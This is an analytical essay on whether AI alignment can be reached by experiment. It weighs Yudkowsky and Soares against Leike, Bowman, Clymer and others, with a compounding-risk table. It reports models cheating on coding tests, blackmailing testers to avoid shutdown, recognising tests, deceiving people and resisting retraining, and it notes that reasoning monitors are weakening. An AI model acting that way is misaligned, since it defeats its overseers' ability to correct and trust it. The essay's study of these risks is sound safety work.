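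Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that measurements are little use to people who can't interpret them. Their example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its builder, OceanGate, fitted sensors to warn of damage to the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving, and in June 2023 the *Titan* imploded, killing all five people aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with a mature theory of such hulls, the company might have known which readings were dangerous.

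Missing theory was only part of the problem at OceanGate. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring would not give enough notice of a failure. The company fired him. He knew enough to say that people shouldn't dive in the submersible, so better theory might not have helped unless the managers had also been willing to listen.

Yudkowsky concedes that AI researchers have many recipes that work, but says that medieval alchemists did too. He accepts a politer comparison for researchers who only try things and make no promises about superintelligence: nineteenth-century metallurgists, who found useful alloys but could not predict their crystal structure.

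Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the book for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They are not neutral, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world, but analogies can't establish how likely failure is. Yudkowsky also compares alignment to the Maginot Line, the French forts that Germany bypassed in 1940, because France had no second chance to build them better. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that Germany had only one try too, and its plan worked. Having only one try makes failure harder to recover from, but the chance of failure depends on how well people can prepare.

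### Small risks over many generations

If AI systems build their successors, even a very reliable safety method has many chances to fail. Clark gives the example of a method that is 99.9% accurate. Suppose this means that each generation has a 99.9% chance of being safe if the one before it was. The chance that all n generations are safe is then:

0.999ⁿ

This is about 95% for 50 generations and 61% for 500. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure.

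| Reliability per generation | After 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the risk stays the same, and that nobody corrects a failure. None of these is certain. If the only danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the method has a hidden flaw that would ruin every generation, the chance of success is still 99.9% after 500 generations. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth with each generation, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure is about 30%.

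In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), Josh Clymer argues that the risk might not grow much because each generation of AI would align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. That successor might also invent better tools for aligning the next one, such as ways to read an AI's internal workings. This answers the worry about one enormous jump in capability, but the small steps are safe only if errors don't accumulate from one to the next.

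Correcting failures makes success much more likely. In 2025 Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a plan to audit a model repeatedly during fine-tuning, the further training that follows its main training run. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developers look for a rough cause, go back to an earlier point and try again. If audits caught nine in ten failures, the reliability of each generation would rise from 99.9% to about 99.99%, and the chance of success after 500 generations would rise from 61% to 95%.

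Repeated attempts can also make an audit less reliable. Suppose an audit passes every good model and one bad model in ten. If half of all attempts produce a good model, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If only one attempt in 100 produces a good model, about 91% of those that pass will be bad. Simply retraining until the audit finds nothing would therefore be dangerous, and developers need to find and fix the cause of a failure so that more of their attempts produce good models.

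A failure can also destroy the means of correcting it. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that having a system for fixing mistakes does not remove the danger of a mistake in that system. Lermen describes the AI equivalent as a misaligned system capable enough to stop people from retraining or replacing it.

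### Finding and fixing failures early

Many safety researchers think trial and error has worked well so far. In early 2025, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo about his concerns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and several companies' models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike writes that the memo "didn't age well".

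Anthropic's main measure of alignment uses one AI to tempt another into misbehaving and a third to judge what happens. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on this measure than the company's models from May. Adding some specially made training data and tasks reduced one class of harmful behaviour by AI agents to almost nothing. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 unusually likely to recognise tests. The model then recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, which suggests that the improvement was not mainly due to the model behaving well when it recognised a test.

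None of these fixes required a theory of neural networks. They are good evidence that people can improve safety by experiment, at least for behaviour they know how to provoke. Similarly, Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned, though he titled his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

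OpenAI could learn even from the ExploitGym incident. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

Dangerous tendencies may also appear before the ability to act on them. In a comment that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks argues that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let researchers study deception and train against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. That is probably true of a superintelligence, but Marks is writing about the weaker systems that come before it. Yudkowsky and Soares's better reply is that developers might train away clumsy deception and leave skilful deception in place.

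Leike accepts that current work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

### Using automated researchers for safety

The automation that speeds up AI could also speed up safety research. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and the agents that worked on weak-to-strong training are an early example. Leike thinks people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He argues that people could check such a model's work because it would be in their own field.

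Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could check an AI's alignment plans. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that researchers can't reliably tell good plans from bad ones even when other people write them and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Asking an AI for new plans until nobody can find a fault might just produce plans too complicated to check.

This problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. He suggests using automated researchers for experiments that improve evaluation methods, such as ways to detect a model that is secretly working against its developers. People could then use the better methods to check harder work. But Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on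 hard tasks without clear answers, despite focusing on them for much of the year.

A reader commenting on Leike's essay raised another problem. Human scientists correct many of their errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a reviewer built from that model may miss it too. More copies would then produce more research without making it more reliable.

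### How much carries over to stronger systems

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that researchers can learn something from experiments on weaker AI. Commenters on *Irretrievability* came to describe the disagreement as being about whether those lessons will be enough for systems that could cause an irreversible disaster, a question researchers can partly test.

They could develop a safety method on small models, then apply it unchanged to much larger ones and check the results with tests that played no part in its development. The automated researchers' method against deception worked when it was tried on a larger model, which was a small start. Leike's optimism would look much better founded if methods kept working over several bigger jumps in model size. If each jump exposed a new kind of failure, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, even if developers fixed every one.

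In another test, one team would train a hidden fault into a model and a second team would look for it. Repeating this with more capable models would show whether audits are keeping up. The results would be most useful if pessimists and optimists both made their predictions beforehand. Otherwise a pessimist can treat good behaviour as concealment, and an optimist can treat every repaired fault as progress.

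Pachocki thinks such checks now matter more than alignment methods, because there is no satisfactory theory of how models will generalise to new situations and people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company has tried not to train that reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning.

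No safe experiment can include an AI that is able to take control. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that this is as much a problem for theorists as for experimenters, since neither can test their ideas on such an AI. It proposes making each increase in capability smaller, so that less depends on lessons from weaker systems, and testing each new system where a failure would be survivable. Developers would have to move more slowly, and the essay concedes that competition over AI would first have to ease considerably.
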